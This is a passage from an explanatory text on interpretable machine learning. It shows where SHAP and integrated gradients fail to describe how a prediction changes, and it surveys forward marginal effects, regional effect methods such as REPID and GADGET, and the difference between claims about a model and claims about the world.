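The two numbers come from different comparisons. SHAP compares A's value of 0 with the values of x1 in the whole data set, most of which are higher and go with higher predictions. A's share is therefore negative, and for the same reason A's prediction would rise a lot if x1 were higher. The FME compares A's present value with the value one unit above it, regardless of the other observations.

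A SHAP value comes closest to describing a swap, in which an observation takes its x1 from a randomly chosen observation. If C takes its x1 from each of the four observations in turn, its predictions are 0, 4, 6 and 6, which average 4, or 2 below its actual prediction. The same swap changes the predictions for A, B and D by 2.5, −0.5 and −2 on average. All four changes have the opposite sign to the SHAP value, so a positive SHAP value here means that the current x1 makes the prediction higher than it would be on average after the swap. The sizes don't match exactly, because SHAP also averages over the case where x2 is unknown. A patient considering a diet wants to know what would happen if she lost weight, which is a different question from what would happen if she had a random other patient's weight.

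In a linear model, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the slope. In the small model, x1 averages 1.5, and the same division gives 2.08, −0.25, 3.25 and 0.92 for A, B, C and D. The FMEs are 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the division gives the wrong sign for B and D and a large gain for C, where the FME is zero.

The sign of a SHAP value can also depend on the other data points. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the function x1 − x2², with independent features, at x2 = 4. If x2 is uniformly distributed from 2 to 5, the average of x2² is 13, and the SHAP value of x2 is −16 + 13 = −3. If x2 is uniformly distributed from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. In both cases, the slope at x2 = 4 is −8, and raising x2 from 4 to 5 lowers the prediction by 9.

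A SHAP value of zero can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model in which feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0, even though the prediction stays close to its original value only if feature 1 keeps its present value.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such mismatches can occur at any case, for a broad class of models. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

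- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give it for its own function alone.

SHAP with independent sampling has both properties. So does integrated gradients, as long as the model is smooth enough. For a reference case r, integrated gradients defines the attribution of feature j as

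IGⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + t·(x − r)) dt

This attribution is the feature's distance from the reference times its average slope on the way to x. For D with A as the reference, the slope in x1 falls steadily from 4 at A to −1 at D, averaging 1.5, so x1's attribution is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. But D's FME for x1 + 1 is −2, meaning that raising x1 by 1 from D would lower the prediction by 2.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around its present one, and some of the baseline data lie outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in whatever way the user wants to test inside the interval and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

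The idea of the proof fits into an example with one feature. Suppose a model predicts risk from weight alone, and the baseline consists of five patients who weigh 65, 70, 75, 80 and 95 kg. The heaviest is the patient with the 18% risk, and she wants to know what losing 5 kg would do. Here are three models she might be facing:

| Model | Prediction at 95 kg | Prediction at 85 kg | Average for the other four | SHAP value of weight | Effect of losing 5 kg |
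|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 15% | 8% | +8 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 21% | 8% | +8 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 18% | 15% | 28% | −8 | −1.5 |

Each model is a straight line from 85 kg upwards and another straight line below that. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the prediction minus the average prediction over all five patients. Weight has the same SHAP value in models 1 and 2, although losing 5 kg lowers the prediction in one and raises it in the other. Models 1 and 3 make the same predictions from 85 kg upwards but have opposite SHAP values. The patient's question is about the model near 95 kg, but the attribution also depends on predictions for people who weigh much less. A flexible model can combine any behaviour near her weight with any average elsewhere. The argument also holds with more features because, by linearity, adding separate terms for them doesn't change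 the attribution of weight.

Now suppose someone uses the SHAP value to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with weight. The rule must treat models 1 and 2 alike, since it sees the same number for both. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for model 1 and 1 − p for model 2. Taking the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models, and the same over all falling models, therefore gives

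P(correct, worst rising model) + P(correct, worst falling model) ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches this limit (0.5 + 0.5), and so does always answering "rises" (1 + 0). No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher sum, even if it also uses the patient's own weight and the baseline data, because the theorem holds for any fixed case and baseline.

The same result also applies to whether the prediction reacts to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that this inference is correct. Its proof covers SHAP with independent sampling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling but leave the proof to future work.

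### The wrong sign in simple polynomials

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign misleads in a very simple class of models:

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

Here n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and a comes from a standard normal distribution. The case is x = 1, and the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. The proof also uses a baseline average of zero for x itself, although the printed statement omits this condition. The attribution and the slope are then

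attribution = a·(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1

slope = n·a − 1

The slope is positive once a exceeds 1/n, which is at most 0.5, but the attribution is positive only once a exceeds 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]), which is at least 2. When a is between these thresholds, the attribution is negative even though the prediction rises with x. For example, if a = 1, n = 2 and x² averages 0.75, the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is +1.

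A standard normal variable falls between 0.5 and 2 about 29% of the time, so the sign is wrong at least that often. The exact probability depends on n and the baseline, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is always between 25% and 50%. These percentages describe randomly drawn polynomials and may not apply to models trained on data.

### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues studied trained models using eight standard data sets, five of them tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three of them images. They trained ten neural networks on each data set with different random seeds and drew 20 test cases. For each case, they made 20 copies with one feature changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the predictions.

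These predictions gave the correct answers for two tasks. The first was to tell whether moving the feature up or down gives the higher average prediction. The second was to tell whether the prediction is sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80% of comparable tests. Bilodeau and colleagues answered "up" when the attribution exceeded a threshold and "sensitive" when its absolute value did. They tried 40 thresholds for each task and compared the results with random guessing.

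SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tables, three local methods sometimes did much better: plain slopes, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the case. But they failed in many other comparisons, and on the images no method clearly beat guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tables are often quite simple, so that the slope at one point is more informative about the surrounding area.

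The direction task puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive slope gets a negative SHAP value when its value is below average. A rule that uses only the attribution, and not whether the feature is above or below average, would therefore do little better than guessing on such a model too. This probably also explains why integrated gradients did better when the reference case used feature minimums rather than averages. No feature can be below its minimum, so the attribution then has the same sign as the average slope.

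The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the usual way of reading an attribution, but weaker evidence that attributions for these networks contain no usable information about changes.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the features and run the model again. To find out whether a prediction reacts to a feature, one can draw n random values near the present one and check whether any of them changes the output. This works if the model's slope has a known limit L, because the output then can't rise and fall again within an arbitrarily narrow gap between the tested values. For one feature that may move by up to δ, and a change in output of at least ε, the chance of detecting the change is

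1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five predictions give a chance of about 92%. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of such reactions without false alarms takes roughly 20,000 predictions.

That is the computation needed to search through all small changes in ten features, and a single named change still takes only one new prediction. Finding the correct answers in the experiment took 20 predictions per feature, or 200 for ten features, while estimating the SHAP values for one case in a table took about 50,000, from 500 subsets with 100 reference rows each.

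### Models that escape the theorem

The theorem allows for misleading attributions but doesn't imply that every attribution misleads. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the practical question is how simple a model must be for its attributions to be informative about its behaviour nearby.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all models in a class that make the same prediction for the case, and keep those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the starting set, where Rademacher complexity indicates how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

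By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. Slopes have the same problem: they are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its steepness and curvature have low enough limits. Developers can reduce the problem by disclosing how simple or stable their model is.

Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless without such assurances. This is too harsh for questions about prediction levels, because SHAP still divides the gap between a prediction and the average among the features, as designed. A single FME would probably fail their test too, since it gives the model's output at only one more point, though that is the point the patient asked about.

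Additive models are another exception, because the difference between two heights in a feature's SHAP dependence plot equals the change in the prediction when the feature moves between those two values. This no longer holds when features interact, because changing one feature then also changes the SHAP values of others. For example, raising C's x1 from 2 to 3 lowers the SHAP value of x1 by 0.25 and raises that of x2 by 0.25, so the prediction doesn't change.

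SHAP values can rise with a feature even when increasing that feature would lower the prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a heart-disease model. It plots the SHAP values of age for one patient and for the 50 most similar patients. The values rise with age, but raising this patient's age with the other features fixed lowers the predicted risk.

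One proposal is that developers supply an "explanation card" with each explanation. For SHAP, the card shows a dependence plot for similar patients, with a curve fitted to its points. Two more lines show the largest and smallest changes in prediction when each of these patients gets a different value of the feature. If the lines are close together, a doctor can use the curve to estimate roughly how the prediction would change. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against using it this way.

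Günther and colleagues also prove that a model is nearly additive in a region if each feature's SHAP values there depend almost entirely on that feature. If there are d features and each leaves a variance of at most ε unexplained in its own SHAP values, some additive model approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features and an unexplained standard deviation of 1 percentage point for each, the bound allows a typical error of up to 10 points.

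The two lines on the card come from changing a feature and predicting again, so the developer has to compute real changes to find out whether the SHAP values describe them. A doctor who only wants to know about one change for one patient can use the FME and doesn't need SHAP.

A defender of SHAP can also reply that it was designed to explain prediction levels and does so. Slides from the LMU Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning explain a day for which a model predicts 2,573 bike rentals, compared with an average of 4,515. SHAP attributes +34 to humidity, −322 to wind speed and −1,654 to temperature, which add up to the shortfall of 1,942. The temperature was about 5 °C, so it makes sense that the cold is the main reason for the low prediction. A reader who knows that cold weather discourages cycling would not take the −1,654 to mean that warmer weather would reduce rentals, but could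 make that mistake with an unfamiliar feature, such as a laboratory score.

### How people read SHAP values

People seem to read too much into feature importance partly because it is easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation, using a logistic regression and a decision tree. Some statements followed from the explanation and others went beyond it. Participants understood feature importance better than counterfactual explanations, but were also more likely to read things into it that it didn't contain. Those who did so tended to be overconfident.

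Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked specifically at SHAP and questions about change. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who saw explanations of a neural network's score for a credit applicant. All nine correctly identified which features had raised or lowered the score, but four also used the SHAP values to work out what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. That would be good advice if the score rose steadily with each feature, but a SHAP plot doesn't show whether it does.

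Showing the participants SHAP values, ICE curves and a counterfactual explanation together didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Many kept using their favorite explanation and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people. Each participant saw either SHAP values or ICE curves, first for two practice applicants and then for two new ones. They answered ten questions about the new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer only four, so the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". With SHAP, these six covered the effect of increasing a feature, what the applicant should change to reach a given score, and how the model treats applicants in general.

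One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. Two other groups could also question a chatbot during practice, but not during the test. One version of the chatbot said why the explanation couldn't be used to answer a question, and the full version also supplied one that could.

| Help during practice | SHAP: answerable questions correct | SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | ICE: unanswerable questions recognised |
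|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also supplies a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

An ICE curve does answer questions about change, so the low figures for ICE don't make it the worse choice for them. The questions it couldn't answer were ones such as which feature had contributed most to the current score. People seem to use each method for questions that the other answers.

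The chatbots clearly helped. Participants who used them also did better on the answerable SHAP questions, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But part of the gain may come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without one, and their instructions suggested questions very similar to those in the test.

Professionals make related mistakes. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. They found that researchers commonly infer the direction and strength of a feature's effect from such explanations, and that about 42.5% of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the data as well as the model. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts expect from explanations under European data-protection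 law. Two participants thought SHAP explanations might mislead people, while another said they helped in understanding the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that systematic evidence on how explanation methods serve their users is still scarce.

Some of the confusion comes from displays that rank features without giving a direction, so *φ-Table* (2025) puts a coefficient and its uncertainty next to each feature's SHAP importance. This helps with global summaries, but a patient who asks about her own weight needs a result for her own case. The full chatbot in the credit study can give its users individual results of this kind, because one of its tools changes the feature values a user names and computes the new prediction.

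## Summarising local effects over a data set

A forward marginal effect (FME) describes how one change in the features affects the prediction for one observation. A hospital that uses the diabetes model for 10,000 patients may also want to know how losing 5 kg generally changes their predicted risks. To reduce the 10,000 effects to a few numbers, it can average them all, compute the effect for a typical patient, or average within groups of patients whose effects are similar.

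### Averaging over everyone

In the small model, increasing x1 by 1 changes the predictions by 3, 1, 0 and −2, so the average marginal effect (AME) is 0.5. A reader who sees only the AME would expect a small rise and would not guess that one prediction stays the same and another falls by 2.

The AME is 1.33 without D, whose step ends outside the data. But D is also the only observation whose prediction falls, so a report should state which observations an AME includes.

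It should also give the spread. The fmeffects package prints both for every feature. These are some of the results that Löwe and colleagues report for their forest of daily bike rentals:

| Change to each day | Average effect | Standard deviation | Middle half of the effects | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year instead of first | 1,791 | 524 | 1,422 to 2,194 | 365 |
| Rain instead of dry weather | −803 | 384 | −1,055 to −543 | 710 |
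| 1 °C warmer | 58 | 165 | −20 to 108 | 731 |
| Wind 1 mph faster | −25 | 77 | −57 to 14 | 731 |

The average describes the effect of the year fairly well, since most days gain well over 1,000 rentals. It describes the effect of temperature poorly, because the standard deviation is almost three times the average and at least a quarter of the days lose rentals. Löwe and colleagues suggest starting with such a table and looking for subgroups where the spread is large. If the analyst finds no useful subgroups, they can still report individual effects.

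### Effects at average or chosen values

The marginal effect at means uses an artificial observation with average feature values, which in the small model are x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0.5. Raising x1 by 1 changes the prediction from 4.5 to 5. This effect of 0.5 equals the AME only because the effect of the step, 3 − 2·x1 + x2, is linear in both features.

In a logistic regression, the average effect usually differs from the effect at an average observation. For patients at 5% and 50% risk, losing 5 kg lowers the risk by 1.9 and 12.2 percentage points, an average of 7.1. For a patient halfway between them in log-odds, whose risk is 18.7%, it lowers the risk by 6.4 points. The gap can be larger with a tree-based model, because the effect at the average depends on whether one artificial patient is near a jump in the prediction. That patient may also be impossible, since in the small model, for example,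 no observation has x2 = 0.5.

For a marginal effect at representative values, the analyst can fix only some of the features and leave the others as observed. This looks similar to averaging over a subgroup, but the two can point in opposite directions:

| Summary for x1 + 1 | Cases | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| x2 set to 0 | all four, altered where necessary | 0 |
| x2 set to 1 | all four, altered where necessary | 1 |
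| x2 is 0 | A and B | 2 |
| x2 is 1 | C and D | −1 |

Setting x2 to 1 instead of 0 increases the effect of x1 by 1, because of the product in the formula. Yet the observations that actually have x2 = 1 show a lower effect than the others, because they also have high values of x1, where the function is flatter or falling. The upper two rows suit questions about how the features interact in the model. The lower two, which start from each person's observed values, suit questions about what would happen to the people in each group.

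### Letting a tree find the subgroups

The average over a subgroup is a conditional average marginal effect (cAME). For a subgroup G with n_G observations and a step h,

cAME(G, h) = (1/n_G) · Σ_{i in G} [f(xᵢ + h, cᵢ) − f(xᵢ, cᵢ)]

The analyst could choose the groups by hand, for example by sex or age. Scholbeck and colleagues instead search for groups with similar effects:

1. Choose a step, compute the FME for every observation, and remove those that extrapolate.
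2. Fit a regression tree that predicts the FMEs from the features.
3. Treat each leaf of the tree as a subgroup, and report its size, its mean FME and the standard deviation.

A common kind of regression tree tries every threshold on every feature and chooses the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared deviations from the group means. In the small model, this sum is 13 before splitting. Separating A and B from C and D reduces it to 4, the lowest possible total for two groups, and gives cAMEs of 2 and −1. The rules "x1 up to 1" and "x2 = 0" both produce this split, so whichever one the tree prints is weak evidence about which feature is responsible.

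Scholbeck and colleagues want effects to be similar within subgroups and different between them. The subgroups should also cover all the data without overlapping, preferably be large, and change little when the data change slightly. A tree guarantees full coverage without overlap. The other aims can conflict, since further splits make the effects in each group more alike but the groups smaller. For some models, there may be no useful subgroups.

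Stability is the hardest aim to meet. If D is excluded from the small model because it involves extrapolation, the best split separates A (average 3) from B and C (average 0.5), so removing one observation moves B to a different group. In larger trees, a change in an early split affects all the splits below it. Searching all possible trees for the best one generally takes too much computation, so the usual algorithms choose one split at a time.

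Scholbeck and colleagues use conditional inference trees, which split only where a permutation test finds a statistically significant association. They also recommend refitting the tree to resampled data and checking whether the same subgroups reappear. This check should compare the subgroups rather than the trees, because trees with different splits can define the same subgroups. A random forest would be more stable than one tree, but it would not give a single set of subgroups to report.

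### White wines and warm days

Scholbeck and colleagues used a support vector machine to predict white-wine ratings and found that raising each wine's pH by 0.3 had an average effect of about zero. They then set the tree to make exactly one split, which separated wines with up to 11.4% alcohol from stronger wines. The average effect was 0.12 rating points in the first group and −0.39 in the second. These effects average to about zero only if the first group has roughly three times as many wines as the second.

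They repeated the search 500 times, each on 63.2% of the data, and got the same split every time. Goldstein and colleagues had seen a similar interaction in the ICE curves of a neural network, but they had to pick out alcohol themselves. The resampling is good evidence that the first split is stable, but weaker evidence about further splits, which are usually less stable.

The result for bike rentals is more dramatic. Raising the temperature by 5 °C adds 307 predicted rentals on average, with a standard deviation of 611. Löwe and colleagues asked for two subgroups and got a split at about 16 °C:

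| Days | Average effect of +5 °C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 307 | 611 |
| Up to about 16 °C | 728 | 437 |
| Warmer | −196 | 355 |

The split accounts for about 57% of the variance in the effects, calculated from these figures. A bike company would learn much more from the two averages than from the overall average of 307, which has the wrong sign for warm days. But the spread of effects on warm days is larger than the average fall, so the forest probably predicts a rise in rentals for a fair number of those days.

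The two examples have different explanations. Alcohol changes how the model responds to pH, which is an interaction. In the bike example, the tree split on temperature itself, so the groups differ in where the days start on the temperature curve. This can happen without any interaction. In one of Scholbeck and colleagues' simulations, the model had only one feature, and the tree still divided that feature's range into intervals with different average effects.

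### Grouping curves by shape

Regional methods also exist for prediction levels. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, group ICE curves with similar shapes and draw a separate partial dependence (PD) curve for each group. An older method, VINE, first clusters the curves and then looks for a rule to describe each cluster, so the rules can overlap and the analyst has to choose the number of clusters. REPID searches for the rules directly:

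1. Compute the ICE curves for one feature and subtract from each curve its own average height.
2. At every grid value, add up the squared distances between the curves and their mean. The total over the grid measures how much the shapes differ.
3. Try every threshold on every other feature, and choose the split with the smallest total over the two resulting groups.
4. Repeat within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

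With cᵢ*(v) for the centred curve of observation i at grid value v, and c̄_G(v) for the mean of these curves in group G, the quantity to minimise is the sum over the two groups of

R(G) = Σ_v Σ_{i in G} [cᵢ*(v) − c̄_G(v)]²

Centring removes differences in height between curves that come from the other features alone, so R depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. For x1 in the small model, R is 5 over all four observations. Splitting on x2 reduces R to zero, because A and B share one curve and C and D share the other.

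Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 simulated observations in which the slope of x2 was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x1 and x3. REPID split first on x3, which removed 83.5% of the differences in shape, and then on x1 in both groups, which removed another 14%. These reductions also rank the features by how strongly they interact with x2. Herbinger and colleagues compared this ranking with a version of the H-statistic for pairs of features. When they reduced a feature's separate effect without changing its interaction, the H-statistic rose, but REPID's ranking stayed correct.

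Real data are less tidy, and in a forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers, splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the differences between the age curves. Predicted survival fell steeply from birth to about age 20 to 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but stayed high at all ages for women in the upper and middle classes. The single PD curve, which falls until age 20 and then flattens, describes neither group well.

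### What each kind of grouping misses

REPID and the tree on FMEs find the same two groups in the small model, but REPID summarises each group with a curve and the tree uses a single number, the cAME. The regional curve for A and B has heights 0, 3, 4 and 3, from which a reader can recover A's effect of 3 and B's effect of 1. The cAME averages these effects to 2 for both observations. When the curves in a group share one shape, subtracting two heights on the regional curve gives the right change for every member, which an ordinary PD curve can't do when features interact.

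Grouping curves also separates observations that have the same FME but differently shaped curves. C's FME is zero because its prediction rises and then falls back to its starting value. An observation with a flat curve would also have an FME of zero, so separating the two would not improve the fit of a tree on FMEs.

The reverse happens when the function is nonlinear but has no interactions. If we remove the product from the small model, increasing x1 by 1 has effects of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for A, B, C and D. All the ICE curves have the same shape, so REPID keeps the observations together, whereas the tree on FMEs separates A and B, whose average effect is 2, from C and D, whose average is −2. With REPID, the bike company would miss the two temperature groups, because REPID never splits on the feature whose curve it draws.

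REPID compares curves over the whole range of a feature, including values far from those of most patients. Suppose that smoking strongly changes the shape of the curves above 130 kg, while age determines how losing 5 kg changes the prediction for patients around 80 kg. REPID may split on smoking first. A tree fitted to the FMEs for this step is more likely to split on age, because the few patients above 130 kg have little influence. FMEs are therefore better for questions about a specific step, while curves are better for finding out how a feature interacts with others. FMEs also work for steps in three or more features, where there is no curve to draw.

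### Regions for several features at once

REPID produces a different set of regions for each feature it examines, which soon becomes confusing. Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET to find one set of regions for several features. GADGET computes R for each feature, adds the results, and chooses the split with the smallest total. It can also split on the features it is examining.

GADGET works with other effect methods if a feature's local effects depend only on terms that involve that feature. For PD it uses centred ICE curves. For accumulated local effects (ALE) it measures how much the slopes vary within each interval, and for SHAP it measures how far the SHAP values lie from a smooth curve fitted to them. If the features are independent and no interactions remain, the regional curves of all the features add up to the model's prediction in that region, apart from a constant.

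The choice of method matters when features are correlated. The REPID paper proves that correlation between the feature of interest and the others doesn't affect REPID's splits, but the proof assumes a given prediction function. The paper's test used a linear model with the correct terms, which extrapolates well, but flexible models may not. Herbinger and colleagues reused the simulation in which the slope of x1 is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3, and trained neural networks on 30 data sets with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x3. GADGET chose the correct first split in all 30 cases with ALE and in 97% with SHAP, but in only 70% with PD, the variant that includes REPID as a special case. The networks' test errors were close to the noise level, so they didn't reveal the problem. Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three methods always chose correctly.

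SHAP divides an interaction among all the features involved, so interactions between three or four features contribute little to the spread. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET typically found five with PD but stopped at two with SHAP, unless it recomputed the SHAP values within each new region, which is slow. With ALE, it tended to split too often, producing a median of seven regions for one model and nine for another.

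Trees can also split on interactions that the model learned by accident. To guard against this, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and measure how much each feature's local effects differ when there is nothing to learn. They keep a feature only if its local effects differ more in the original model than in 95% of the retrained ones. In a test with a near copy of an interacting feature, this check almost always excluded the copy, whereas GADGET without the check split on it. The drawback is having to retrain the model 100 or 200 times.

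Regional curves can reveal differences that matter for fairness. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the risk categories of COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Averaged over 3,373 defendants, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET split the data by age and number of prior crimes, and the gap was especially large for defendants over 32 with many prior crimes and for younger defendants with few. These results describe the imitation model and may not hold for COMPAS.

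### Regional methods in 2026

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) look for regions in which two explanation methods agree. ICE and PD curves disagree because of interactions, and the search for regions where they agree resembles REPID. PD curves and M plots disagree because of dependence between features. In the small model, splitting on x2 removes both disagreements. For the values of x1 that occur in each region, the PD curve and the M plot both give 0 and 3 in one region and 6 and 6 in the other.

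On held-out data for a gradient boosting model of hourly bike rentals, 30% of the disagreement between ICE and PD curves remained after one split, 12% after two levels of splits, and 4% after three. Three levels can produce eight regions, each with its own set of plots. Herbinger and colleagues state that the method works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and weekends, and that smooth changes may require many regions. GRANITE can therefore leave interactions between pairs of features in place and split only on more complex ones. When it did this for the bike model, it split on working days and showed the joint effect of hour and temperature as a surface in each region.

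*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use regions for smooth interactions. In its example, a model of power consumption, the effect of the hour varies with the temperature. REPID's regional curves didn't represent the individual curves well, because any temperature threshold puts quite different curves in the same group. SAILS starts from the local slopes used to compute an ALE curve. Within each interval, it models how the slope depends on the other features by fitting a sum of smooth curves, one for each of those features.

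The slope in x1 of the small model is 4 − 2·x1 + x2, so at any fixed x1 it varies only with x2. Given enough data, SAILS would find the same straight line for x2 in every interval, so at a given x2 the interaction adds a constant amount per unit of x1. If the lines had the same shape but different sizes, the interaction would be a product of two one-feature functions. Heiß and colleagues found that the method works for interactions between pairs of features but has trouble with strong correlations and with interactions among three or more features.

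Software has lagged behind these methods. *Effector* (2024) introduces a Python package for global and regional effects, and its comparison of similar packages, updated in July 2026, lists hardly any others that support regional effects. PyFD covers PD and SHAP but not ALE, and REPID and GADGET exist only as reference code in R. To find subgroups of FMEs, fmeffects can fit either an ordinary regression tree or a conditional inference tree, and the user sets the number of subgroups or the maximum standard deviation within them.

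## What the numbers say about the model and about the world

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because a policy admitted them directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to send patients with asthma home would put them in danger.

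Switching asthma from "no" to "yes" would probably give a negative forward marginal effect (FME) in such a model. That is correct as a claim about the fitted model. It is also correct about the data-generating process (the real-world process behind the records), because patients with asthma did die less often under that policy. But it is false as a claim about an intervention, because asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. These three claims need different evidence, even though they use the same number.

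### Exact effects and estimated averages

A forward marginal effect (FME) or a point on an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is exact for the fitted model, even if the model predicts badly, because it is computed directly from the model's predictions. Partial dependence (PD), accumulated local effects (ALE) and the average marginal effect (AME) describe the cases used to compute them, but they are estimates for a wider population. A SHAP value is usually an estimate even for a single case, because the software samples feature subsets and reference rows.

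Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, estimate this sampling error for PD from the spread of the ICE curves. With n curves, the standard error of the PD curve's height at v is

SE(v) = √( Σᵢ [f(v, cᵢ) − PD(v)]² / [n·(n − 1)] )

In the small model, the ICE curves have heights of 3, 3, 6 and 6 at x1 = 3. The PD curve's height there is 4.5, with a standard error of 0.87 if the four observations are a random sample from a larger population. Between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3, the ICE curves change by −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average change is −0.5, and its standard error, calculated the same way, is smaller, at 0.29, because much of the difference in height between the curves cancels when the change is computed.

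*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a feature has no interactions in the model, its centred PD curve has no sampling error of this kind.

### How closely the model matches the process

A claim about the data-generating process also requires the model to resemble that process. Simulated data allow a direct test, because the true effects are known. Scholbeck and colleagues used a standard test function devised by Jerome Friedman:

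y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

The simulated data had 1,000 cases and no noise. Each case had ten features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only five of them affected y. The model was a support vector machine trained on all ten. Raising x4 by 0.1 should add 1 to y, and the model's predictions rose by 0.92 on average. The same increase in x5 should add 0.5, and the average rise was 0.46. For x6, which isn't in the formula, the average effect was about zero.

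Both effects are 8% too small. The true effect of each step is the same for every case, so the shortfall must come from the model rather than the choice of cases. Real data are noisier. When Scholbeck and colleagues added noise to a simpler function that was partly a straight line, the fitted model curved along the straight part, which distorted its FMEs and non-linearity scores there.

Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so analysts have to rely on how well the model predicts new cases. Models can still disagree about an effect. For example, Zhao and Hastie trained three tree-based models on the fuel economy of 398 cars, and the partial dependence curves for acceleration followed different trends.

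Molnar and colleagues define the true PD curve as the result of applying the PD calculation to the true average outcome at each combination of feature values, instead of to the fitted model. The expected squared error of an estimated curve is then

error = bias² + training variance + sampling variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many models of the same kind, each trained on fresh data. Training variance comes from the differences between those models, and sampling variance from the limited number of cases used to compute the curve. Heiß and colleagues derive this split for both PD and ALE. ALE can have additional bias because it divides the feature's range into intervals, some of which may be empty.

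In one of their simulations, the true function is x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The true PD curve for x1 is a straight line with a variance of about 1. With 1,250 cases, PD curves from well-tuned gradient boosting models had a mean squared error of 0.30 on held-out data, and bias accounted for 96% of it. With 10,000 cases, the error was still 0.18. The same models' ALE curves, compared with the true ALE curve, had errors of 0.047 with 1,250 cases and 0.005 with 10,000.

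The bias in PD probably comes from combinations of x1 and x2 that rarely occur in the data. A model built from smooth curves and pairwise interactions, which suits this function better, had a PD error of only 0.009 with 1,250 cases. Selbæk and Hammer likewise found that the more correlated the features were, the more PD curves had to be rescaled to match a model's predictions.

Analysts disagree about whether to compute such curves on the training data, which the model may have overfitted, or on held-out data, which usually has fewer cases. Heiß and colleagues found that using the training data added negligible bias, even for overfitted models. The number of cases mattered more, particularly for ALE. For overfitted boosting models on Friedman's function, the variance of the ALE curve for x1 was 1.0 on the training data and 4.7 on held-out data. The held-out set had 250 cases for about 100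 intervals, so a typical interval contained two or three cases.

Cross-validation gave the lowest variance, 0.66. Heiß and colleagues trained five models, each on four fifths of the data, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. They recommend using either the training data or cross-validation, but they tested only two types of model and data with few features.

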